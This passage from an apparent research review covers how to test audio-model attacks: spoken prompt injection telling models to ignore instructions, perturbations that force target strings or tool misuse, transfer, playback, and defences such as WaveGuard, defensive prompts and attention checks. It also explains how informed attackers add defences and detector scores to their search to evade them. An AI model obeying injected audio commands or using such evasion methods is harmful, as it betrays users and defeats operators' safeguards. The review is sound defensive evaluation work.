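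Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, reach a similar conclusion with five models. In one of their tests, the user asks a written question about a recording, and a voice inserted in the recording tells the model to ignore other instructions and answer a different question. The share of attacks that failed was more than 90 percentage points higher for the best model than for the worst.

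Models with better scores on a standard instruction-following benchmark tended to be less robust, especially in that test. When the inserted audio was only a sound effect, such as a flushing toilet, they tended to be slightly more robust. That fits the explanation, because a sound effect contains no instruction to follow. But these trends come from only five models, and with so few, a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also report that fine-tuning open models to strengthen particular abilities, including instruction-following, confirmed the trends, which is better evidence than a correlation across five models.

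Neither study's findings apply directly to transcription models. A transcription model that writes down an inserted command has worked correctly, yet a target-substring rule would count the transcript as a successful attack. Robustness to spoken instructions is also a poor predictor of robustness to perturbations. Phi-4-Multimodal was among the more robust models in the instruction test of Hou and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues made it output their tool-related strings 78% to 92% of the time.

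Weak instruction-following should matter less for attacks that force an exact string than for attacks that imitate speech and rely on the model to follow instructions. The model can output a forced string without interpreting it.

### A test with three conditions

A fair comparison has to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the request. Two models and three conditions are enough.

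| Condition | Request | What the target string would be |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, transcribing | None needed | A transcript |
| Qwen2-Audio, transcribing | "Transcribe the speech" | A transcript |
| Qwen2-Audio, answering | An ordinary question, such as when the ferry leaves | Part of a reply |

Whisper and the transcribing Qwen2-Audio perform the same task, so a difference in their success rates is probably due to something about the models. Any difference between the two Qwen2-Audio conditions is due to the request, because the parameters are the same. Without the transcribing Qwen2-Audio condition, the test would mix the two effects.

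The two models should use encoders from the same family. Perturbations built on CTC models hardly affected Whisper in *Hearing the Unspoken*, which suggests that models with different encoders can have quite different weaknesses. Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio are a reasonable but inexact match, because Qwen2-Audio's developers retrained the encoder. A research group with enough computing power could remove that difference by training a small instruction-following model on a frozen Whisper encoder.

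The tester should use the same carriers and targets in all three conditions. Half of the targets could be commands, which are more natural as speech than as replies, and half could be statements such as "the library closes at noon", which work as either. The tester should also record each target's token count and its starting loss in each condition.

The tester should compute a separate perturbation for each condition, using the same number of steps and restarts. The tester should also use several amplitude limits, because at a single limit the success rates may be near 0% or near 100% in every condition, which would hide any difference between them. The tester could also take the perturbation computed for transcription and play it to the same model while it answers a question. If that perturbation fails but a newly computed one succeeds, the change of request has stopped the old perturbation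 from working but has not made the model harder to attack.

The tester can score all three conditions by checking whether the normalised output contains the target. Requiring the whole output to match would penalise Qwen2-Audio for introductory phrases such as "The original content of this audio is:", which Ma and colleagues removed before scoring. However, the substring check also accepts a transcript that contains both the carrier's words and the target, so the tester can report separately how often the target replaced the carrier's words.

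The most informative control plays the target as clean speech, with a synthetic voice saying "the library closes at noon" in the same carrier, loudly enough for a person to understand. The string should appear nearly every time in the two transcribing conditions, and any shortfall shows the limits of the model or the recording. It should appear much less often in the answering condition, because the user asked about the ferry.

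This control also helps to show how the attack works. If, for example, the perturbation produces the string in 60% of replies and clean speech does so in 5%, the perturbation must be doing more than imitating a voice that says the sentence. If, like clean speech, it produces the string often in the transcribing conditions but rarely in replies, imitation is the more likely explanation. Unaltered carriers and random noise are still needed to measure the base rate.

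### Comparing paired results

Every carrier appears in every condition, so the tester can compare results carrier by carrier. For example, a tester could run 100 carriers, each with one target, on both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, after asking Qwen2-Audio to transcribe.

| | Qwen2-Audio: success | Qwen2-Audio: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper: success | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| Whisper: failure | 5 | 10 | 15 |
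| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The success rates are 85% and 60%. The 65 carriers with the same result on both models don't help to show which model is easier to attack. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the other 35. If the models were equally easy to attack, those 35 should divide about evenly. With $b=30$ successes only on Whisper and $c=5$ only on Qwen2-Audio, the statistic is

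$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(30-5)^2}{30+5}\approx 17.9$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 25-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 36 points.

The two percentages alone would not be enough to calculate the statistic. With rates of 85% and 60%, it could be as low as 11.4, if 40 carriers succeeded only on Whisper and 15 only on Qwen2-Audio, or as high as 25, if every carrier that succeeded on Qwen2-Audio also succeeded on Whisper. A published comparison should include all four counts.

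The same 25-point gap could be due to chance in a smaller sample. With 20 carriers, the rates would be the same if the attack succeeded on both models for 11 carriers, only on Whisper for six, only on Qwen2-Audio for one and on neither for two. An exact version of the test, which is better for such small counts, gives a 12.5% probability of a split at least that uneven, so the tester couldn't rule out chance.

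Three conditions make three possible pairs, and testing all of them raises the probability of a significant result by chance. The tester can choose the two comparisons of interest in advance, or require a higher value, about 5.7, for each of the three. If each carrier has several targets, the results for one carrier will tend to be correlated, so the analysis has to treat them as a group instead of counting them as separate carriers.

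Interpreting a significant difference still requires the clean-speech control. Suppose Whisper transcribes the clean target correctly for 98% of carriers and Qwen2-Audio for only 70%. The attack's success rate is then 87% of the clean-speech rate on Whisper and 86% on Qwen2-Audio. If the attack works by imitating speech, Qwen2-Audio's weaker transcription could account for nearly all of the 25-point gap. If it makes the model output the string in some other way, the clean-speech rate doesn't limit its success rate, and the gap may reflect a real difference in how hard the models are to control.

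## Testing playback, transfer and defences

Most of the success rates so far come from feeding digital files directly into the model the attacker used to prepare them. In practice, a phone may record the sound from a loudspeaker, an app may compress it, and the system may run a different model or a defence. A tester can measure each effect by starting with the digital files and changing one condition at a time.

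Suppose 80 of 100 altered recordings make the model output "the library closes at noon". After compression, 60 of those 80 still do, and none of the other 20 do. The success rate has fallen by 20 points, and compression has stopped a quarter of the working recordings. Both figures are worth reporting, because a 20-point loss would leave an attack that started at 25% with a success rate of only 5%. The tester should then apply all the conditions together, in the order the real system uses, because two changes that each leave an attack intact can stop it when combined.

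### Playback through a loudspeaker

A loudspeaker and a microphone alter the balance of frequencies, and the room adds noise and echo. Sadasivan and colleagues played four seconds of attack noise through an HP Chromebook's speaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio. For each version of the noise, they generated ten outputs and searched them for the target string.

Noise prepared only for use as a file never worked when played aloud. The researchers then prepared the noise using randomly altered copies, with up to three kinds of alteration. Time shifts move the end of the noise to the beginning, added noise imitates a noisy room, and frequency masking removes random bands of the sound.

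| Alterations during preparation | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and frequency masking | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Frequency masking clearly matters. The increase from 70% to 100% is only three outputs out of ten, which could easily be chance. The ten outputs also seem to come from a single recording. If so, they show how much the result varies with the model's random sampling, but not how much it varies between playbacks.

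The 2025 version of the paper doesn't state the distance between the laptop and the phone, the volume or the kind of room, so the 100% result could apply to two devices side by side on a desk in a quiet room. Nobody was speaking during the targeted test, so it doesn't show whether the noise would still work while a user was talking. The researchers write that such attacks could scale to many users, but a test with one laptop and one phone is weak evidence for that.

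They also processed the original file and the phone recording of a noise that targets "Hey Qwen". The table gives the success rates.

| Processing | Original file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate × 0.4, × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength or less | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
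| EnCodec at 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |

Neither playback alone nor a 20% change in sample rate alone reduced the attack's success rate, but the two together reduced it to zero. Testing each condition separately would not have revealed this. Many calling apps suppress noise before sending sound, so the recording's 0% success rate at full noise reduction may be closer to real use than the 100% in the first row. The sample-rate results are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the researchers restored the original rate before running the model. If they didn't, the change also sped up or slowed down the sound.

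In a separate playback test, attack noise was played alongside 25 speech recordings, but it wasn't designed to make the model output a particular string. The model's average perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about its own output, was 14.1 with attack noise, 3.0 with random noise and 1.0 with no added noise. The attack disrupts the model when played through the air, but this test can't show whether an attacker could choose the words the model outputs.

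### Can a chosen string transfer to another model?

An attack recording prepared using a substitute model may make the target model output the attacker's string, or it may only make the transcript worse. Testers need to measure these outcomes separately.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, measured both on transcription models. They altered 85 short LibriSpeech recordings at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, and the target for each was another sentence of similar length. They minimised the combined loss on two substitute models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, so that the perturbation would not suit only one model, and kept the version that did best on a third. They also left dropout on, which randomly switches off parts of the substitutes during the search. Without dropout, the attack worked faster on a substitute but no longer transferred.

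All the substitutes had self-supervised pretraining before they learned to transcribe. In this kind of pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled speech, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording. The next table gives results for 12 models that the attackers did not use.

| Models | Targeted score | Untargeted score |
|---|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pretraining on audiobooks, like the substitutes | 50–81% | 100% |
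| Two with self-supervised pretraining on other or more varied speech | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The two outcomes need separate scores, as the last row shows. Those four models got most of the words wrong but produced hardly any of the attacker's words. Some of the errors would have occurred without the attack, since one of the four normally gets 21.7% of words wrong. The comparison also has no random-noise control.

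The targeted score is not a target-substring success rate. Olivier and colleagues define it as

$$\max\big(1-\mathrm{WER}(f(x+d),\,y^*),\,0\big)$$

where WER is the word error rate measured against the target. A score of 50% could mean that half the recordings produced the whole target, or that every recording produced half of it. An attacker who needs an exact command gains nothing in the second case. The unit also matters. When a simpler version of the attack transferred from one wav2vec 2.0 model to another, it scored 44.7% counted by character and 9.5% counted by word. Two unrelated English sentences would already score 15% to 20% by character.

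Adding an n-gram language model raised the targeted word score by 8 to 17 percentage points on each of the nine models tested with and without one. An n-gram model favours common sequences of words, so it corrected near misses when the target was an ordinary English sentence. It also improved normal transcription, cutting one model's word error rate from 6.2% to 3.4%, so operators have a good reason to use it. The table's scores for most of the self-supervised models were measured with a language model. It would presumably help less if the target were an unlikely string, such as a random PIN.

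To find out whether pretraining caused the transfer, the researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 models without it. Perturbations made using well-trained pretrained models had character-level success rates of 25% to 47% on other pretrained models, but at most 11% on models without pretraining. The models without pretraining were also less accurate, but pretrained models with similar or higher error rates were still vulnerable, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

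Olivier and colleagues suggest that forcing a whole sentence requires the two models to share many features, and that self-supervised pretraining makes this more likely. To support this, they trained five small models that differed only in their random seeds and tried to add the single word "But" to the start of a transcript. The attack transferred 18% of the time on average, while an earlier study led by Abdullah had found 0% for whole sentences. The earlier study used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, and Olivier and colleagues didn't measure the shared features directly.

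There is much less evidence of transfer between instruction-following models. Roh and colleagues' perturbations didn't transfer between the three models they tested. Chen and colleagues attacked commercial models that were closely related to the open models they had used, and they acknowledge that transfer between model families is still weak.

### Transfer that only damages the transcript

Untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones, though not to every model. *Hearing the Unspoken* trained a network to generate perturbations against one model and tested them on others. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to between 9% and 19%, and those made for HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to between 4% and 12%. On Whisper small, all four versions of the attack kept the word error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%.

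The researchers conclude that perturbations don't transfer from CTC models to models like Whisper. They point out that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged passage. Their evidence covers one family of attacks and one Whisper model, so the conclusion may not hold for other methods.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper to CTC models. Their attack extracts features from the speech with a self-supervised model, alters them, and rebuilds the sound with a vocoder, a network that turns features into audio. CTC versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 had word error rates of 39.8% and 42.1% on recordings prepared on Whisper small. The main comparison doesn't include speech that went through the vocoder without an attack, so rebuilding the sound may have caused some of these errors.

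Attacks can also affect commercial transcription services. The attack in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* used four substitute models, including Whisper's encoder, and raised word error rates on audiobook speech to 49.6% for iFlytek, 46.1% for GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and 20.0% for Doubao. Random noise at a similar level produced error rates between 3.7% and 6.7%, so the optimisation caused most of the damage. This might be enough for an attacker who wants to make a meeting unsearchable, but it doesn't show that anyone could insert a sentence into the minutes.

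### Compression, filtering and retraining

A simple defence is to process every recording before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the perturbation while keeping the speech usable. The processing also changes ordinary users' recordings, so a test of the defence has to include speech without a perturbation.

In the 2018 tests by Das and colleagues, MP3 and AMR compression each cut targeted success on DeepSpeech to zero. AMR led to fewer transcription errors on attacked recordings, with a word error rate of 66.6% compared with 78.0% for MP3. But it made transcription of unaltered speech worse, raising the word error rate from 36.9% to 48.8%, while MP3 raised it to 40.0%.

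Liao and colleagues give similar figures for a newer model, Whisper small. The table shows its word error rate on English speech. PGD is a standard waveform attack. AudioPure uses a generative model to clean the recording. Adversarial training means training the model on attacked recordings, and the row for it shows one of four variants.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | Muting clip | Vocoder attack |
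|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard's processing | 6.8% | 15.5% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 6.1% | 71.3% |

A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, almost eliminates the muting clip's effect and worsens performance on normal speech by less than two points. It does little against the vocoder attack, which doesn't add noise to a waveform in the way these defences are designed to counter. All four defences would have appeared to work well in a test of only the first two attacks.

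How much a defence reduces accuracy can also depend on the language. On Chinese speech without an attack, AudioPure raised the character error rate from 6.3% to 27.7%. However, the same table gives only 6.0% for recordings with the muting clip that were then processed by AudioPure. An attack shouldn't make speech easier to recognise, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, AudioPure reduced the word error rate of one attacked model, VibeVoice-ASR, from 103.9% to 21.6%, and resampling reduced it to 55.8%. The defence tests don't include clean speech, but the results on speech with random noise give some idea of how much the defences worsen transcription when there is no attack. The model's error rate on noisy speech was 3.9% without a defence, 5.3% after resampling and 8.7% after AudioPure. Changing the playback speed raised it to 57.5%, which few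 users would accept even if the defence stopped every attack.

The same researchers tried to make the tokenizer itself more robust. They trained one on noisy speech, then on 2,000 recordings altered with their own attack, and gave its output to a small language model that had to recognise spoken commands. The new tokenizer scored 92.7 out of 100 on clean speech and 77.9 under attack. The best existing tokenizer in the comparison scored 96.7 and 35.0, so the new one was four points worse on clean speech but about 43 points better under attack. However, the test used the same kind of attack as the training, and perturbations computed on the new tokenizer would be a harder test.

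### WaveGuard and comparing outputs

Some defences try to detect an attack rather than remove it. WaveGuard, published in 2021, makes use of the fact that many perturbations are fragile. It transcribes a recording $x$, processes it, for example by resampling or filtering, and transcribes the processed version $g(x)$. It flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold $\tau$:

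$$\mathrm{CER}\big(f(x),\,f(g(x))\big)>\tau$$

CER is the character error rate. If the ferry notice is transcribed as "the library closes at noon" before processing and as the ferry times afterwards, the two transcripts differ greatly. With unaltered speech, they should be nearly the same. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary recordings.

"WaveGuard" sometimes refers only to the processing, without this comparison. Liao and colleagues, for example, apply the processing and score the resulting transcript. A good result for either the processing or the detector doesn't show that the other works.

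Comparing a model's outputs before and after processing the audio reveals an attack only if the processing stops it from working. Sadasivan and colleagues' original file still produced its target after a 20% change in sample rate, so a detector that used this change would have missed it. The detector would have caught the phone recording, which no longer produced the target after the change. An attack built to survive compression or resampling may therefore also escape detectors that rely on them.

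Instruction-following models create another difficulty, because two good answers to the same question can have different wording. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the character error rate with the difference between the model's output scores before and after processing. The AUC was below 0.6 for all four kinds of processing they tried. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary recording, so guessing gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the processing fails to remove their echo-like perturbation and that the new measure is unstable. Asking the model for a transcript and using the character error rate would help show which problem matters more.

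### Prompts and other defences against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues also tested defences that need no change to the recording. The simplest adds a warning about injected instructions to the prompt, with examples of normal and attacked inputs. Another asks the model whether its answer fits the user's request. A third, the attention check, compares how strongly the generated words depend on the audio and on the request.

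| Defence | Effect on AudioHijack | Cost to normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and examples in the prompt | Success falls by less than 7 points, except for refusals and phishing links | Not reported |
| Model reviews its own answer | Detects 28% of attacks | Flags 4% of unaltered recordings |
| Compare outputs with part of the audio masked | AUC of 0.71–0.85 | Flags 21–36% of unaltered recordings if it misses the same share of attacks |
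| Compare outputs after WaveGuard's processing | AUC below 0.6 | Many false alarms at any useful detection rate |
| Attention check | Detects 93% of attacks | 2% of flagged recordings are false alarms |

The warning had little effect even though the attacker had not prepared for it. Telling Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise didn't stop Sadasivan and colleagues' playback attack either. A defensive prompt could still make a model worse at ordinary tasks. For instance, the model might refuse to discuss a recording in which someone gives an order, so a test should include such recordings.

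When the model reviewed its own answers, it almost never detected refusals or claims that the recording was empty, because those answers look like honest replies. It was better at detecting openly malicious answers.

The attention check looks much more promising, but the last column depends on how many of the test recordings were attacks. If half of them were, a 2% share of false alarms among the flagged recordings means that the check flags about 1.9% of ordinary recordings. In a service that receives 10,000 recordings, ten of them altered, it would catch about nine attacks and flag about 190 ordinary recordings. The self-review would catch about three attacks and flag 400 ordinary ones. Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what the service does with flagged recordings. Asking the user to confirm a payment is less of a burden than refusing to process the recording.

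### An attacker who knows about the defence

A defence that stops an existing attack may only have stopped an attacker who didn't expect it. An informed attacker can include the processing $g$ in the search:

$$\min_{d}\;L\big(f(g(x+d)),\,y^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d\|\le\epsilon$$

If the defence chooses its processing at random, the attacker can minimise the average loss over the possible choices. If it uses a detector, the attacker can add the detector's score to the loss, so that the search favours recordings the detector is less likely to flag. If it uses a defensive prompt, the attacker can include that prompt among those used for training.

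Compression can seem a stronger defence when it is tested only against attackers who don't adapt to it. Das and colleagues described it as effective in 2018, but said they had assumed a non-adaptive attacker. They wrote that an adaptive attack would be far too slow and often wouldn't find a solution. In 2026, Roh and colleagues included Opus compression in CodecAttack's search, and the attack often survived that compression. Without this step, it failed completely on music at low bitrates.

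These studies used different models and codecs, so CodecAttack doesn't prove that MP3 would fail to protect DeepSpeech. Training with the codec wasn't enough by itself, since the waveform attack trained that way mostly failed. But the later results do show that the zeros from 2018 measured how fragile one attack was when it had not been prepared for compression. The same caution applies to CodecAttack's near-zero success on Qwen2-Audio with speech compressed with AAC-LC, because Roh and colleagues hadn't included that codec in the search.

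When Sadasivan and colleagues played their noise through a loudspeaker, the attack succeeded 0% or 100% of the time, depending on how they had prepared the noise. Noise that they shifted in time kept working only if they had prepared it with time shifts. EnCodec stopped nearly all of their attacks, but they didn't try an attack prepared for EnCodec, and they expect that attackers could adapt. CodecAttack makes its changes in EnCodec's encoded form of the audio, so it would be an obvious attack to try.

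Chen and colleagues tested the attention check, one of the defences against AudioHijack, against an attacker who knew about it. This attacker reduced the part of the loss that draws the model's attention to the audio. Detection fell from 93% to 69%, and false alarms rose from 2% to 10% of flagged recordings. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points, because most of its success came from training on many requests.

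This test was still fairly mild because the attacker changed one setting and didn't include the detector's score in the search. A stronger attacker might push detection below 69%. If we assume equal numbers, as before, a 69% detection rate means the service with 10,000 recordings would catch about seven of the ten attacks and flag nearly 770 ordinary recordings.

### The minimum a report should cover

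The table lists the conditions a report needs to cover if it claims that an attack works outside the laboratory or that a defence stops it. Every row needs the number of successes and the number of attempts, scored by the same rule. Unaltered recordings and random noise should go through the same steps as the attack recordings.

| Condition | What to report |
|---|---|
| Digital file, model used for preparation | Success rate before any other change |
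| Compression and resampling | Codec, bitrate and sample rate, with the loss from each step alone |
| Playback | Devices, distance, room, volume, background speech and number of separate recordings |
| Full route into the real system | Success rate with all the steps in their real order, at the system's own settings |
| Another model | Target-string success and word error rate separately, for all recordings and not only those that worked before |
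| Defence, unprepared attacker | Success or detection rate, with accuracy and false alarms on ordinary recordings |
| Defence, informed attacker | The same figures, with what the attacker knew and how long the search ran |

When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature setting above Voxtral-Mini's default of 0.7, the success rate for tool misuse fell faster than the other success rates, probably because a tool call has to follow an exact format. A test at a temperature of zero could therefore overstate the risk of unauthorised actions in particular.

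Which rows are needed depends on the claim. An attack on uploaded music doesn't need to be tested through a loudspeaker, and an attack on a model that anyone can download doesn't need a transfer test. A claim about a smart speaker needs both playback and the full route, with several separate recordings at each distance, because ten outputs from one recording don't measure how the attack performs across a room. A claim that a defence works always needs the last row.
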